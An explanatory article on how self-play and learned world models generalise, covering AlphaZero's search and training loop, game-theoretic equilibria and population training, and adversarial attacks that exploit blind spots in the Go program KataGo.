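# How self-play and learned world models generalise to novel situations in general-purpose AI systems

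## Background: self-play, world models and kinds of novelty

Self-play and world models are two ways to give an AI system training experience that no person collected. In self-play, copies or earlier versions of a system act as its opponents or partners, or set its tasks. For example, a chess program can play both White and Black and learn from the games. A world model is a learned predictor of how an environment changes in response to actions, which lets a system simulate an action before taking it. Researchers developed both ideas largely in games and small control problems with fixed rules, whereas general-purpose systems have to handle requests and surroundings that their developers did not foresee.

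### A robot, a block and a table

Suppose a robot arm has to push a wooden block across a table onto a marked square. The *environment* is everything that responds to the system's commands: the table, the block, the arm's joints and the physics that governs them. The *state* is the full set of facts that, together with the next action, determine what can happen next, such as the block's position, speed and weight, and the friction of the table. The system receives only partial information about the state, called an *observation*. Here that is a camera image, which shows where the block is but not how much it weighs. An *action* is one command to the motors. The *reward* is a number, here 1 when the block is on the square and 0 otherwise. *Reinforcement learning* means adjusting a system by trial and error so that it collects more total reward.

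The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, by which the system chooses an action given what it has observed. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes it as

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t, g),$$

where $a_t$ is the action at time $t$, $h_t$ is the history of observations and actions so far, and $g$ is the task. The sign $\sim$ means "drawn at random from", since a policy may mix its choices. The history earns its place in the formula: the camera cannot show the block's weight, but the distance that the block slid after the last push gives it away. The environment then moves to a new state,

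$$s_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t, e),$$

with $e$ standing for the particular environment, this table and not the one next door.

*Value* is the total reward that a system can expect from a state onward if it keeps to its policy. When the arm first touches the block on the correct side, it earns no reward, but the value rises. Values are hard to learn because reward tends to come late. If the block reaches the square after forty commands, the system has to work out which of them deserve the credit. In *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, Tesauro (1995) calls this difficulty by its standard name, the "temporal credit assignment" problem.

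One more term matters for everything about generalisation. The *training distribution* is the range of situations that training contains, together with how often each comes up. Say the developers used plain wooden blocks of 100 to 400 grams, on a dry table, and always started them on the left half. That fixes part of the distribution. The policy fixes the rest, because it determines where the arm goes: an arm that only ever pushes from behind produces no data about pushing from the side. Zhu's formal goal for a generalist agent is to find the policy with the highest expected reward, averaged over environments and tasks,

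$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{e,g}\Big[\sum_t r_g(s_t, a_t)\Big],$$

where $r_g$ is the reward for task $g$. A policy can do very well on such an average and still fail wherever the average put little or no weight.

### Two sources of experience

Self-play with the block could be a game in which one copy of the policy pushes the block somewhere and another copy has to get it to the same place from a fresh start. If the first copy earns reward for setting tasks that are difficult for the second, the tasks get harder as the copies improve, without anyone designing them. Both copies learn from real physics, but the weak point is variety. If neither copy ever goes near the edge of the table, neither has any experience of blocks falling off.

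A world model can be built by training a network on the arm's recorded pushes to predict the next state from the current state and an action. Feeding each prediction back in with the next action gives a *rollout*, a sequence of predicted states. The system can compare the rollouts of several candidate action sequences and choose the best, which is *planning*, or it can train a policy inside the rollouts without using the real arm. Varied experience is easy to generate because the network will produce a prediction for any command. The weak point is instead accuracy, since predictions may be wrong for commands unlike the recorded ones.

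The term "world model" is used loosely. Zhu lists predictive dynamics models, video generators, learned simulators and models that output actions alongside predictions as systems that go by the name. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games*, use it for an agent's whole internal representation of an environment, including its rules, objects and causal relations. In the narrower sense, a world model predicts what follows from an action. This sense has the advantage that one can check the prediction by taking the action and observing the result.

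### Early history

*Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) describes a program that learned to play better checkers than its author in 8 or 10 hours of machine play. It scored positions by a weighted sum of features and learned by changing the weights. At first the program simply played both sides, and Samuel had little success in getting it to generalise. He then split it into two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha revised its weights after every move, while Beta kept its weights for a whole game and adopted Alpha's whenever Alpha won. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (Samuel, 1967) acknowledges that the program still could not outplay masters. Tesauro's TD-Gammon, which played backgammon, used a neural network instead of a weighted sum. The network started from random weights and chose the moves for both sides. After each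 move, the training rule shifted the network's previous estimate of the outcome towards its new one. After 200,000 games with only the raw board as input, it played at a strong intermediate level. A later version, with hand-made features and a shallow search, lost to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point over 40 games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which combined self-play with search and used no hand-made features. It started from random play, given only the rules, and lost none of its 100 games of chess against the champion program Stockfish.

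Craik (1943), in *The Nature of Explanation*, proposed that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of reality in its head and can use it to try out alternatives before acting. His example of a model was Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like the sea but combines oscillations in the way the tides do. He also observed that any such model must break down somewhere because it differs from the thing it imitates. In 1990 Schmidhuber, in *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments*, described a pair of neural networks. One learned to predict the other's next inputs, including "pain" and "pleasure" signals, and the other, the controller, used those predictions to learn how to act. He also identified a problem he named deadlock, in which the controller keeps repeating one action and the model never gets data about the alternatives. At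 the same conference Thrun, Möller and Linden (1990), in *Planning with an Adaptive World Model*, used a learned model to plan for a robotics task. Several groups had already built learned models of video games when Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained one on recorded screen images and used it in place of the game to train a controller. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes their paper as a revival of the 1990 design with a new toolkit.

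### What makes a system general-purpose

Samuel distinguished general-purpose learning machines, which he thought were a long way off, from programs like his own that need reprogramming for each new application. AlphaZero falls somewhere between the two. Silver and colleagues used the same general-purpose algorithm and network architecture, with nearly the same settings, for chess, shogi and Go, but they trained a separate network to specialise in each game.

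A system is general-purpose when one trained policy handles many tasks in many environments and receives the task at the time of use. In Zhu's account, the agent is given the task $g$ but must infer from its observations which environment $e$ it is in, such as a kitchen or a warehouse. Large language models are the most familiar example, and they receive the task as a written request. Generality is a matter of degree, but it changes what "unfamiliar" can mean. Every input to a chess network is a legal chess position, whereas there is no comparable list of possible inputs for a system that takes requests in plain language.

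### Three kinds of novelty

Something is novel only relative to a body of training data, and there are at least three ways for it to be so.

A *new instance of a familiar task* changes the particulars but keeps the rules. Nearly every backgammon position is a new instance, because the game has more than $10^{20}$ states and 200,000 games pass through only about ten million. TD-Gammon was therefore generalising to new instances in almost every game it played. In the tabletop example, a new instance would be a 250-gram block that starts where no training block had started. Ying and colleagues point out that many tests of generalisation stay within this kind of novelty, altering the starting conditions, dynamics or scenery while keeping the rules and objectives fixed.

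A *novel combination* consists of parts that each occurred in training, but never together. In a platform game, some training levels might have icy floors and others an enemy that chases the player, while the new level has both. Ying and colleagues suggest merging existing games as one way to make new ones. For the robot, suppose training now covers light and heavy blocks on a dry table, but only light blocks on a wet one. A heavy block on a wet table is then a novel combination.

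A *new part or rule* is one that did not appear in training in any form. Ying and colleagues describe a puzzle from AutumnBench, a set of small grid worlds that come without instructions, in which adding a grey block makes a balloon sink. A player can discover this only by trying it. The physical counterpart might be a magnet under the right half of the table and a block with an iron core, when all the training blocks were plain wood.

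A model that succeeds on new instances may still fail on novel combinations. The force needed to keep a block sliding is its weight multiplied by a friction coefficient. Suppose the blocks weigh 1 and 4 newtons (about 100 and 400 grams), and the coefficient is 0.5 for the dry table and 0.2 for the wet one. Training then contains three cases: 0.5 newtons for light and dry, 2.0 for heavy and dry, and 0.2 for light and wet. One network might fit them by learning the multiplication, and another by learning that water reduces the force by 0.3 newtons. No number of further tests with light blocks on wet tables would distinguish the two networks. For the heavy block on the wet table, the first network correctly predicts 0.8 newtons, while the second predicts 1.7, enough to send the block well past the square.

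With the magnet, there is no correct rule hiding in the data for a better network to find. A table with a magnet beneath it and a table without one give identical results as long as every block is plain wood, so no method of learning from those results can tell the two apart. The system needs fresh information. It can push the iron block and watch, or someone can tell it. (A system that had met magnets in some other setting might guess quickly, in which case the magnet is closer to a novel combination for that system.)

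Success with the hardest of the three kinds of novelty does not imply success with the others. People generally work out the rules of an unfamiliar video game within minutes, according to Ying and colleagues, while programs reach superhuman play at Go or Atari games after millions or billions of steps in one fixed environment. The programs are far better than people at new instances of their own game, but their scores are not evidence that they could learn another.

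It is often hard to tell which kind of novelty a test of a general-purpose system contains, because nobody knows everything in the training data. A supposedly new game may have a walkthrough online, and a game that is new stops being so once systems have trained on it. Ying and colleagues therefore want benchmarks that keep generating new games. Benchmarking is in a worse state for world models than for language models. The Chinese newspaper 科技日报 (Science and Technology Daily), in *世界模型* (2026), reported in December that world models still had no agreed standard for evaluation. It also reported that a review of 102 public benchmarks in robotics, world models and neighbouring fields had found some builders judging evaluations in which they also competed.

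### The central question

Ha and Schmidhuber found that a controller trained inside a world model could succeed or fail in the real game depending on how random the model's rollouts were. In one experiment, the player has to dodge fireballs in a version of the shooting game Doom. They recorded 10,000 episodes of random play, trained a world model on them, and then trained a controller entirely inside the model's rollouts. In the real game, which it had never played, the controller survived for about 1,100 time steps on average, where 750 counts as solving the task. When they reduced the randomness of the rollouts, the same procedure produced a controller that survived 2,086 steps out of a possible 2,100 in simulation but only 193 in the real game, slightly fewer than the 210 survived by a player taking random actions.

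Self-play and world models let a system learn from experience that it generated or imagined. Whether self-play prepares the system for novel situations depends largely on whether games against copies of itself contain the situations that an unfamiliar opponent would create. For a world model, it depends on whether the predictions remain accurate in the states the policy reaches. Either method could succeed on new instances but fail on new combinations or new rules.

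## How self-play generates experience and skill

### The AlphaZero loop

AlphaZero learns by repeatedly playing against itself. Its network evaluates positions, a search improves on those evaluations to choose moves for both sides, and the network then trains on the finished games.

The network takes a board position $s$ and outputs a probability $p(a \mid s)$ for each move $a$. It also outputs an estimate $v$ of the final result for the player whose turn it is (+1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss). The weights start out random, so at first both outputs are useless.

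Before each move, AlphaZero runs a *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. A single pass, or simulation, starts from the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position that the tree does not yet contain. The network estimates the value of that position, and the search adds the estimate to a running average for every move on the path, reversing the sign for the opponent's moves. On the way down, the search picks moves by a formula that *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020) writes, in slightly different notation, as

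$$\arg\max_a \left[ Q(s,a) + c \cdot p(a \mid s) \cdot \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b n(s,b)}}{1 + n(s,a)} \right].$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the average value found so far after move $a$, $n(s,a)$ is the number of simulations that have chosen $a$ from $s$, the sum runs over all moves $b$ available in $s$, and $c$ is a constant. The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second favours moves that the network gives a high probability, and it shrinks as a move is chosen more often.

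Suppose $c = 1$ and nine simulations have passed through a position. Eight chose move A, which has a probability of 0.7 and an average value of 0.1. One chose move B, which has a probability of 0.2 and a value of 0.3. Move A scores $0.1 + 0.7 \times 3/9 = 0.33$ and move B scores $0.3 + 0.2 \times 3/2 = 0.60$. The next simulation therefore tries B, even though the network assigned A a higher probability.

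In training, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations per move. The share of them that chose move $a$ at the root of the tree, $\hat\pi(a \mid s)$, is the search's recommendation, and the program draws its actual move at random in those proportions. Silver and colleagues also add noise to the network's probabilities at the root, so that the search sometimes tries moves it would otherwise neglect. When the game ends, the rules determine the result $z$. Every position in the game then serves as a training example with two targets, the search's proportions and the result. Training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss

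$$l = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \hat\pi(a \mid s) \log p(a \mid s) + \lambda \lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term penalises wrong forecasts of the result. If the network gave $v = 0.2$ and the player went on to win, this term contributes $0.8^2 = 0.64$. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities match the search's proportions. The third penalises large weights, which discourages the network from memorising its examples, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty.

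The loop works because a search of 800 simulations usually finds better moves than the network does alone. Training moves the network towards the search's choices, and the next search then starts from a better network, so there is nearly always something slightly stronger to imitate. For chess, Silver and colleagues ran the loop for nine hours and 44 million games. AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, worked in batches of 25,000 games with 1,600 simulations per move, according to Plaat's *Learning to Play* (2026). A new network replaced the old one in self-play only if it beat it by a margin of 55%. AlphaZero dropped this test and updated its network continually.

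### Why a copy makes a good teacher

A program that plays against a copy of itself wins about as often as it loses, so the result depends on its moves. A beginner who only played a world champion would lose every game, and every move would get the same label, −1, which gives no information about which moves were better. In self-play, the opponent improves along with the program, so the games stay informative without anyone adjusting the difficulty. In *GAMESMITH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list this automatic curriculum among their reasons for training language models on two-player games. They also point out that the reward averaged over both seats is always zero, because one side's gain is the other's loss. To handle this, their training treats each seat in turn as the learner and the other as part of the environment.

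*Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) compares training opponents in a card game with hidden hands. One learning method scored 80.5%, 50.2% and 32.5% in three evaluations after training against its current self, but 75.4%, 44.1% and 28.8% after training against a pool of its earlier versions. Training against one fixed, scripted opponent gave results in between. The paper's explanation is that older versions add variety but put less pressure on the learner's current weaknesses.

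### How search handles positions the network never saw

Like TD-Gammon, AlphaZero encounters new positions in almost every game, because Go has roughly $10^{172}$ possible states and training used about 2.9 billion positions. Part of its skill in new positions comes from the network generalising from similar ones. The rest comes from the search, which can correct the network's errors without changing its weights.

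Suppose that the network wrongly gives an unfamiliar chess position a value of +0.4, when in fact the opponent can force mate in two moves. The search follows possible replies using the exact rules. Once simulations reach the mate, the rules score it as −1, the averages along that path fall, and later simulations turn to other moves. The correction required no training example resembling the position. It required only that the rules be known and that the search reach the mate. (Some later systems search with a learned model in place of the rules.)

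Even when the search does not reach the end of the game, it averages the network's estimates over many later positions. Silver and colleagues argue that errors in these estimates tend to cancel out. Conventional chess programs instead pass the score of the single best line back to the root, so the largest error reaches the root too. But averaging does not help when the network makes the same mistake throughout a branch of the tree.

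More search also reduces the influence of the network's habits. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* shows that the search's proportions approximate the solution of

$$\max_{y} \left[ \sum_a Q(s,a)\, y(a) - \lambda_N\, \mathrm{KL}(p, y) \right], \qquad \lambda_N = c\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{|A| + N},$$

where $y$ is any set of move probabilities, $N$ is the number of simulations, $|A|$ is the number of legal moves, and KL measures how far $y$ departs from the network's probabilities $p$. The search thus trades off good results against staying close to the network. With 30 legal moves, the weight $\lambda_N$ on staying close falls from $0.088c$ after 50 simulations to $0.034c$ after 800.

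The Go program KataGo, which learns in the same general way as AlphaZero, shows roughly how much search can strengthen a fixed network. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2023) estimates that, without search, KataGo's strongest network at the time was comparable to a top-100 European player. With 4,096 search simulations per move, the same network was much stronger than the best human players.

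### What an equilibrium guarantees

A two-player game is *zero-sum* when one player's gain is always the other's loss. Write $u(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ for player 1's average payoff when the players use policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, so that player 2 receives $-u$. A pair of policies $(\pi_1^*, \pi_2^*)$ is a *Nash equilibrium* if neither player can gain by changing policy alone. Call player 1's payoff at the equilibrium $V$, the value of the game. Since $\pi_2^*$ is already player 2's best reply to $\pi_1^*$, any other reply leaves player 1 at least as well off:

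$$u(\pi_1^*, \pi_2) \ge V \quad \text{for every } \pi_2.$$

This is a strong form of generalisation, because an equilibrium policy needs no experience of a particular opponent to average at least $V$ against it. It may still lose individual games, and in many games $V$ favours the player who moves first.

*Exploitability* measures how far a policy falls short of this standard. For player 1 it is $V - \min_{\pi_2} u(\pi_1, \pi_2)$, the amount the best possible opponent gains relative to the value of the game. For a set of policies, one per player, *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as the average, across players, of what each could gain by switching to a best reply while the others keep their policies. In a two-player zero-sum game, this equals the average of the two policies' separate exploitabilities.

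In rock-paper-scissors, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the value of the game is 0. Consider a policy that plays rock with probability 0.5, paper with 0.3 and scissors with 0.2. Against an opponent who always plays paper, it loses with rock and wins with scissors, so it averages $-0.5 + 0.2 = -0.3$ per game. It averages 0.1 against constant rock and 0.2 against constant scissors. Constant paper is therefore its worst opponent, and the policy's exploitability is 0.3. The equilibrium policy plays each option a third of the time and averages 0 against every opponent. It never loses on average, but it does not take full advantage of weak opponents, such as one who always plays rock and would lose every game to constant paper.

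The guarantee disappears with a third player. Suppose three players each choose A or B, and anyone who chooses alone pays 1 to each of the other two. "Everyone plays A" is an equilibrium, because a player who switched alone would lose 2. But if the other two both move to B, the player who stays with A loses 2. Randomising does not solve the problem, because two opponents who both pick the player's less likely option together win at least 1 from the player on average.

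When players share an interest, self-play can cause problems because there may be several equilibria. Two drivers are safe if both keep left or both keep right. A policy that learned to keep left by playing with its own copy has reached a perfect equilibrium, but it will crash into a partner that learned to keep right with its own copies.

Even in two-player zero-sum games, the guarantee applies only to an equilibrium policy, and training may not produce one. Researchers have proved that idealised versions of self-play converge. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* cites a proof that one family of methods gets within any chosen distance of equilibrium in time polynomial in the number of states. That bound offers no practical assurance for a game with $10^{172}$ states. A real training run visits a tiny fraction of them, and nothing ensures that the policy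 is near equilibrium in the rest.

### Cycles and how to avoid them

Training only against the latest copy can make policies cycle through the same strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, the best reply to a policy that always plays rock is to always play paper, the best reply to that is to always play scissors, and the best reply to that is to always play rock again. Exploitability stays at 1 throughout because each policy can lose every game to the right opponent, even though each new policy's perfect record against the previous one looks like steady progress.

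*Fictitious play* instead trains each new policy against an even mixture of all earlier ones. The best reply to rock is paper, as before, and the best reply to half rock and half paper is paper again. Scissors then does as well as paper against the mixture of one rock and two papers. If ties go to the option used less so far, the first six policies are rock, paper, paper, scissors, scissors, scissors. An opponent who knows only those proportions can win at most 1/6 per game on average. In two-player zero-sum games, the mixture converges to an equilibrium. The newest policy does not converge, since here it still plays a single option every time, so a player has to draw one of the stored policies at random for each game.

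Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, generalise this idea into *policy-space response oracles*, or PSRO. The method keeps a population of policies for each player, beginning with one that acts at random. It plays the policies against each other and records the average payoffs in a table. From the table it computes a set of weights over the population, called a meta-strategy. It then uses reinforcement learning to train a new policy against opponents drawn with those weights, adds the new policy to the population, and starts again. Several older methods differ only in their weights:

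| Opponents that the new policy trains against | Method |
|---|---|
| The current learning copy | Independent learning, including plain self-play |
| Only the most recent finished policy | Iterated best response |
| All earlier policies equally | Fictitious play |
| An equilibrium of the payoff table | Double oracle |

Double oracle reaches an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games if its replies are exact, but in the worst case it has to add every possible policy first. Lanctot and colleagues point out that a policy trained only against equilibrium opponents learns nothing about situations that no equilibrium policy creates. Their version of PSRO therefore gives every policy in the population at least a small chance of being the opponent.

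They tested a faster approximation of PSRO on laser tag, where two players score points by tagging each other with beams. The game is not zero-sum, because a tagged player loses no points. They first trained pairs of players together and then matched players from different training runs. On three maps, these mixed pairs earned 34%, 63% and 72% less than the pairs that had trained together, although the runs differed only in their random seeds. Training against populations of policies reduced the losses to between 5.5% and 15%. PSRO requires a lot of computation, because it has to simulate games for every combination of policies. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) tries to do without those games.

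AlphaStar, a program for the video game StarCraft II, used a more elaborate population, called a league. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, gave the league's main agents a mixed diet of opponents: 35% of games against current main agents, 50% against all past players, and 15% against past opponents that exposed a weakness or that the agent could no longer beat. For past players, they set the probability of facing opponent $B$ in proportion to

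$$\big(1 - P[A \text{ beats } B]\big)^k,$$

where $A$ is the learner and $k$ controls how strongly the choice favours difficult opponents. With $k = 2$, three opponents whom the learner beats 90%, 50% and 20% of the time would supply about 1%, 28% and 71% of its games. Fictitious play would give each of them a third and waste many games on an opponent the learner already beats.

The league also contained exploiters, agents that did not have to play well in general. Main exploiters trained only to beat the main agents, and league exploiters looked for strategies that no agent in the league could counter. In small-scale tests, adding both kinds raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824. Another test showed that ratings can miss skills that agents forget through cycling. Agents trained by plain self-play had nearly the same rating as agents that also met past players (1,519 against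 1,540), but they won only 46% of games against their most difficult past version, compared with about 70% for agents trained with a mixture of past opponents.

The full AlphaStar league trained for 44 days, and its agents ended up above 99.8% of ranked human players. Vinyals and colleagues note that the matches behind this ranking did not measure how AlphaStar would fare against someone who played it repeatedly and looked for weaknesses. Exploiter agents find only the weaknesses that their training leads them to, and *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* reports that exploiters with assigned goals are much better at finding them. Even a very strong agent can be part of a cycle in which each player beats the next. Wang and colleagues trained an opponent that beats the Go program KataGo but loses to amateurs, whom KataGo beats.

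### The policy chooses its own training data

Like the robot arm that only ever pushes from behind, a self-play policy gets data only about the situations it reaches. If $d_\pi(s)$ is the share of training time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$, and $\ell(s)$ is its error there, training reduces roughly

$$\sum_s d_\pi(s)\, \ell(s).$$

An error in a position that arises once in a million games contributes almost nothing to this sum, but an opponent who knows how to force that position can make it arise in every game. A system can therefore perform superbly on average in self-play and still be highly exploitable.

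Because of the selection formula, a network that underrates a strong move may keep underrating it. Suppose the network gives such a move a probability of 0.001. After 800 simulations, the exploration term for that move, if unvisited, is only $0.001 \times \sqrt{800} = 0.028$ with $c = 1$, so the search may never try it. The move then gets no visits, and training pushes its probability lower still. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* identifies this weakness in the search, which improves its targets only for moves it has tried at least once. Noise at the root and millions of games counteract the problem, probably enough for most sensible chess moves. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero discovered each of the 12 most popular human openings by itself and defeated Stockfish from all of them. But it had also played those openings often in training, so the matches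 are better evidence of broad coverage than of skill in positions outside that coverage.

Noise helps much less when a good alternative takes thousands of correct actions. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of a StarCraft policy that has learned to fight with ground units. If it builds a few aircraft by chance, it will use them badly and lose more often, so training discourages aircraft before the policy has learned to use them well. The researchers avoided this problem by first training their agents on 971,000 recorded human games, then penalising them for drifting too far from human play. Without any human data, an agent in their small-scale tests reached a rating of only 149, compared with 418 for the easiest opponent built into the game.

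Lanier, Monette and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games*, separated reaching a situation from knowing what to do in it. They took small card games, including a four-card version of the bidding game Goofspiel, and made players walk across a grid to the square for the card they wanted. The time limit allowed no wasted steps, and a player who failed to arrive forfeited. The game's strategy was unchanged, so the researchers could still calculate exploitability exactly. When the walk took 20 steps, ordinary self-play stayed at an exploitability of about 6 and learned essentially nothing.

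They then started some or all training games from states recorded in 1,000 earlier games, and exploitability kept falling. The recorded players had walked correctly but picked their cards at random, so the recordings provided coverage of the game's states but no good strategy to copy.

Changing the starting points can also mislead training in games with hidden information. Suppose player 2 has to guess which of two moves player 1 has secretly made. If every training game starts just after a recorded move, player 2 learns how often the recorded players made each move, which may differ from how often a good opponent would. In a game that Lanier and colleagues designed to show this, starting only from recorded states left exploitability above 0.7, while normal starts brought it close to zero in a version of the game without walking. To address the problem, they mixed both kinds of start and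 marked in the policy's input which kind each game used. The policy could then use the recorded starts to learn to walk and the normal ones to learn what to expect of its opponent.

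## Why self-play skill can fail against unfamiliar opponents and partners

The best-documented failure of self-play skill is KataGo losing to an opponent that amateurs can beat. In cooperative games, the problem is different because a system may work well with copies of itself but badly with anyone else.

### The ring attack on KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. Stones of the same colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its *liberties*. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty.

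Wang and colleagues trained an adversary, a program designed only to beat one particular opponent. It learned much as AlphaZero did, except that it played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself. When its search needed a move for the other side, it took the move from KataGo's network. The researchers therefore needed to run that network on any position, but not to see its weights.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules in use. The researchers then barred KataGo from such passes and trained another adversary, which found a more serious weakness. This adversary gets KataGo to build a group that forms a large ring around some of the adversary's stones. KataGo's network wrongly evaluates the ring as safe while the adversary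 surrounds and captures it. A human amateur would prevent this by capturing the weak stones inside the ring first. KataGo's estimated chance of winning is above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture.

With 4,096 simulations per move, KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to this adversary, which used only 600. If each side plays Black equally often, the value of the game is zero, so KataGo's exploitability with 4,096 simulations is at least 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. A Go expert on the team learned the method from the game records and used it, without a computer's help, to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start.

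Other superhuman Go programs share KataGo's weakness. With no further training, the same adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the adversary loses to amateurs, so it should win almost no games against programs this strong.

### Three attempts at a defence

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested three ways of removing the weakness, then trained new adversaries against each defended network.

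*Training on attack positions.* In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-made positions containing rings, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. Lanier and colleagues used recorded starts in a similar way in card games. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but Wang and colleagues trained it further against a patched network, and it won 47% of games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move. Tseng and colleagues then trained a new attack against the December 2023 network. Wu added positions from this attack to the training data, and by May 2024 the attack's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues responded by training another adversary, which builds larger, more oblong rings. It beat the May 2024 network in 56% of games even when KataGo ran 65,536 simulations per move.

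They also found the "gift attack", a weakness that doesn't involve rings. KataGo needlessly lets its opponent capture two stones. It then needs to take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. Adding training examples fixed this weakness. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network but none of 200 against its successor from May.

In nine rounds of attack and defence, the researchers alternated between training KataGo against the current adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. In the defence phase, 18% of games were against the adversary and the rest were ordinary self-play, to preserve general skill. With at least 16 simulations per move, each new KataGo usually beat the adversary it had trained against and all earlier ones. But the last adversary, trained with 26% of the final network's computation,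 still won 42% of games at 65,536 simulations. Another adversary started from an early version that had not yet learned to build rings, and it rediscovered them. It won 81% of games at 512 simulations after training with less than 5% of its victim's computation. The defence also weakened KataGo somewhat in ordinary play, and the original KataGo beat the hardened network in 66% of games at 4,096 simulations each.

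KataGo uses a convolutional network, in which each layer mostly combines information from neighbouring points on the board. In a *vision transformer*, a single layer can combine information from every point on the board. Tseng and colleagues trained a vision transformer from scratch by self-play, and it reached the level of top human players with 32,768 simulations per move. The original adversary, which had not been trained against it, won 2.5% of games when the transformer used 512 simulations per move. A retrained version of the adversary won 78% when the transformer used 65,536.

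| Network under attack | Adversary | Wins at 512 simulations | Wins at 4,096 | Wins at 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original ring attack | – | 97% | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift attack | 91% | – | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | – | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger rings | – | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Adversary from the ninth round | – | 59% | 42% |
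| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained adversary | 81% | 4% | – |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | – | – | 78% |

The transformer result is strong evidence that the weakness can occur without convolution. It is weaker evidence about transformers in general, because this network was trained for only 563 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor working for one day), while KataGo's was trained for more than 20,000. Tseng and colleagues leave open whether a much deeper transformer would avoid the weakness.

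### Is self-play to blame?

Tseng and colleagues ruled out convolution as the sole cause and suspect self-play itself. They reason that a program has little incentive to explore when its opponent has the same strength and habits. An opponent that evaluated rings differently would have tried to capture one. But if both copies evaluate a ring as safe, the attacker doesn't try to surround it and the defender doesn't protect it, so they never play the game that would expose the mistake.

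Wu had proposed a different explanation in 2023, in the discussion of a post titled *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. He suggested that KataGo counts a group's liberties by passing running totals from stone to neighbouring stone. Suppose twelve stones in a line each touch one liberty of their own. The total grows by one at each stone and correctly reaches 12 at the far end. If the stones instead form a closed ring, the total comes back to where it began and keeps growing, so after two circuits the group appears to have 24 liberties and looks much safer than it is. A correct method would have to track which stones it had already counted, which is harder to learn. Wu estimated that large, vulnerable rings arise in fewer than 0.1% of games, so the simpler method is almost always good enough.

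He had some evidence for this, because the misjudgement usually vanished when he edited a position to break the ring but kept the inner stones surrounded. He was over 70% confident that the convolutional design and the shortage of data together accounted for most of the problem, though he had no idea whether a transformer would share it. Results from the vision transformer have since weakened the case for blaming the convolutional design.

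*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared a convolutional network with one that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. Each network played the original adversary 30 times from each of 24 positions that already contained rings. The convolutional network lost 70.44% of its games, while the mixed network still lost 23.91%, so the design makes a difference. But nobody trained a new adversary against the mixed network, and each of Tseng and colleagues' defences also looked much better before they trained new adversaries against it.

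The same experiment suggests that self-play is not the only cause. Both networks learned from a million games between strong human players, without any self-play, and the convolutional one still misjudged rings badly.

The rarity of rings fits all of these results better than self-play alone or convolution alone. Large rings are rare in human games as well as in self-play. Wu remarks that one appearing in top professional play is usually news. Self-play does not correct the shortage, because two copies with the same blind spot rarely create such positions.

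Rarity does not explain why so many added examples helped so little. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of Tseng and colleagues' work, Wu points to the many ways rings can differ. The ring may be large or small, the stones inside may be alive or dead, and either group may be racing a third one for liberties. What the network learns from one arrangement carries over poorly to the next, and an adversary needs only one arrangement that the network gets wrong. By the standards of the first section, most of these arrangements are at worst novel combinations, since stones, liberties and captures are all familiar. A person who understands why one ring is in danger can apply the idea to the others.

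In the gift attack, the network seems to make a similar mistake, applying a rule of thumb that nearly always works to a case where it fails. Wu found that the network's predictions in these positions did not change when he changed the game's rule on repetition. That rule hardly ever affects the result, and the shape that the adversary sets up is common and harmless in ordinary games, so almost nothing in training pushed the network to learn the one case in which the two interact.

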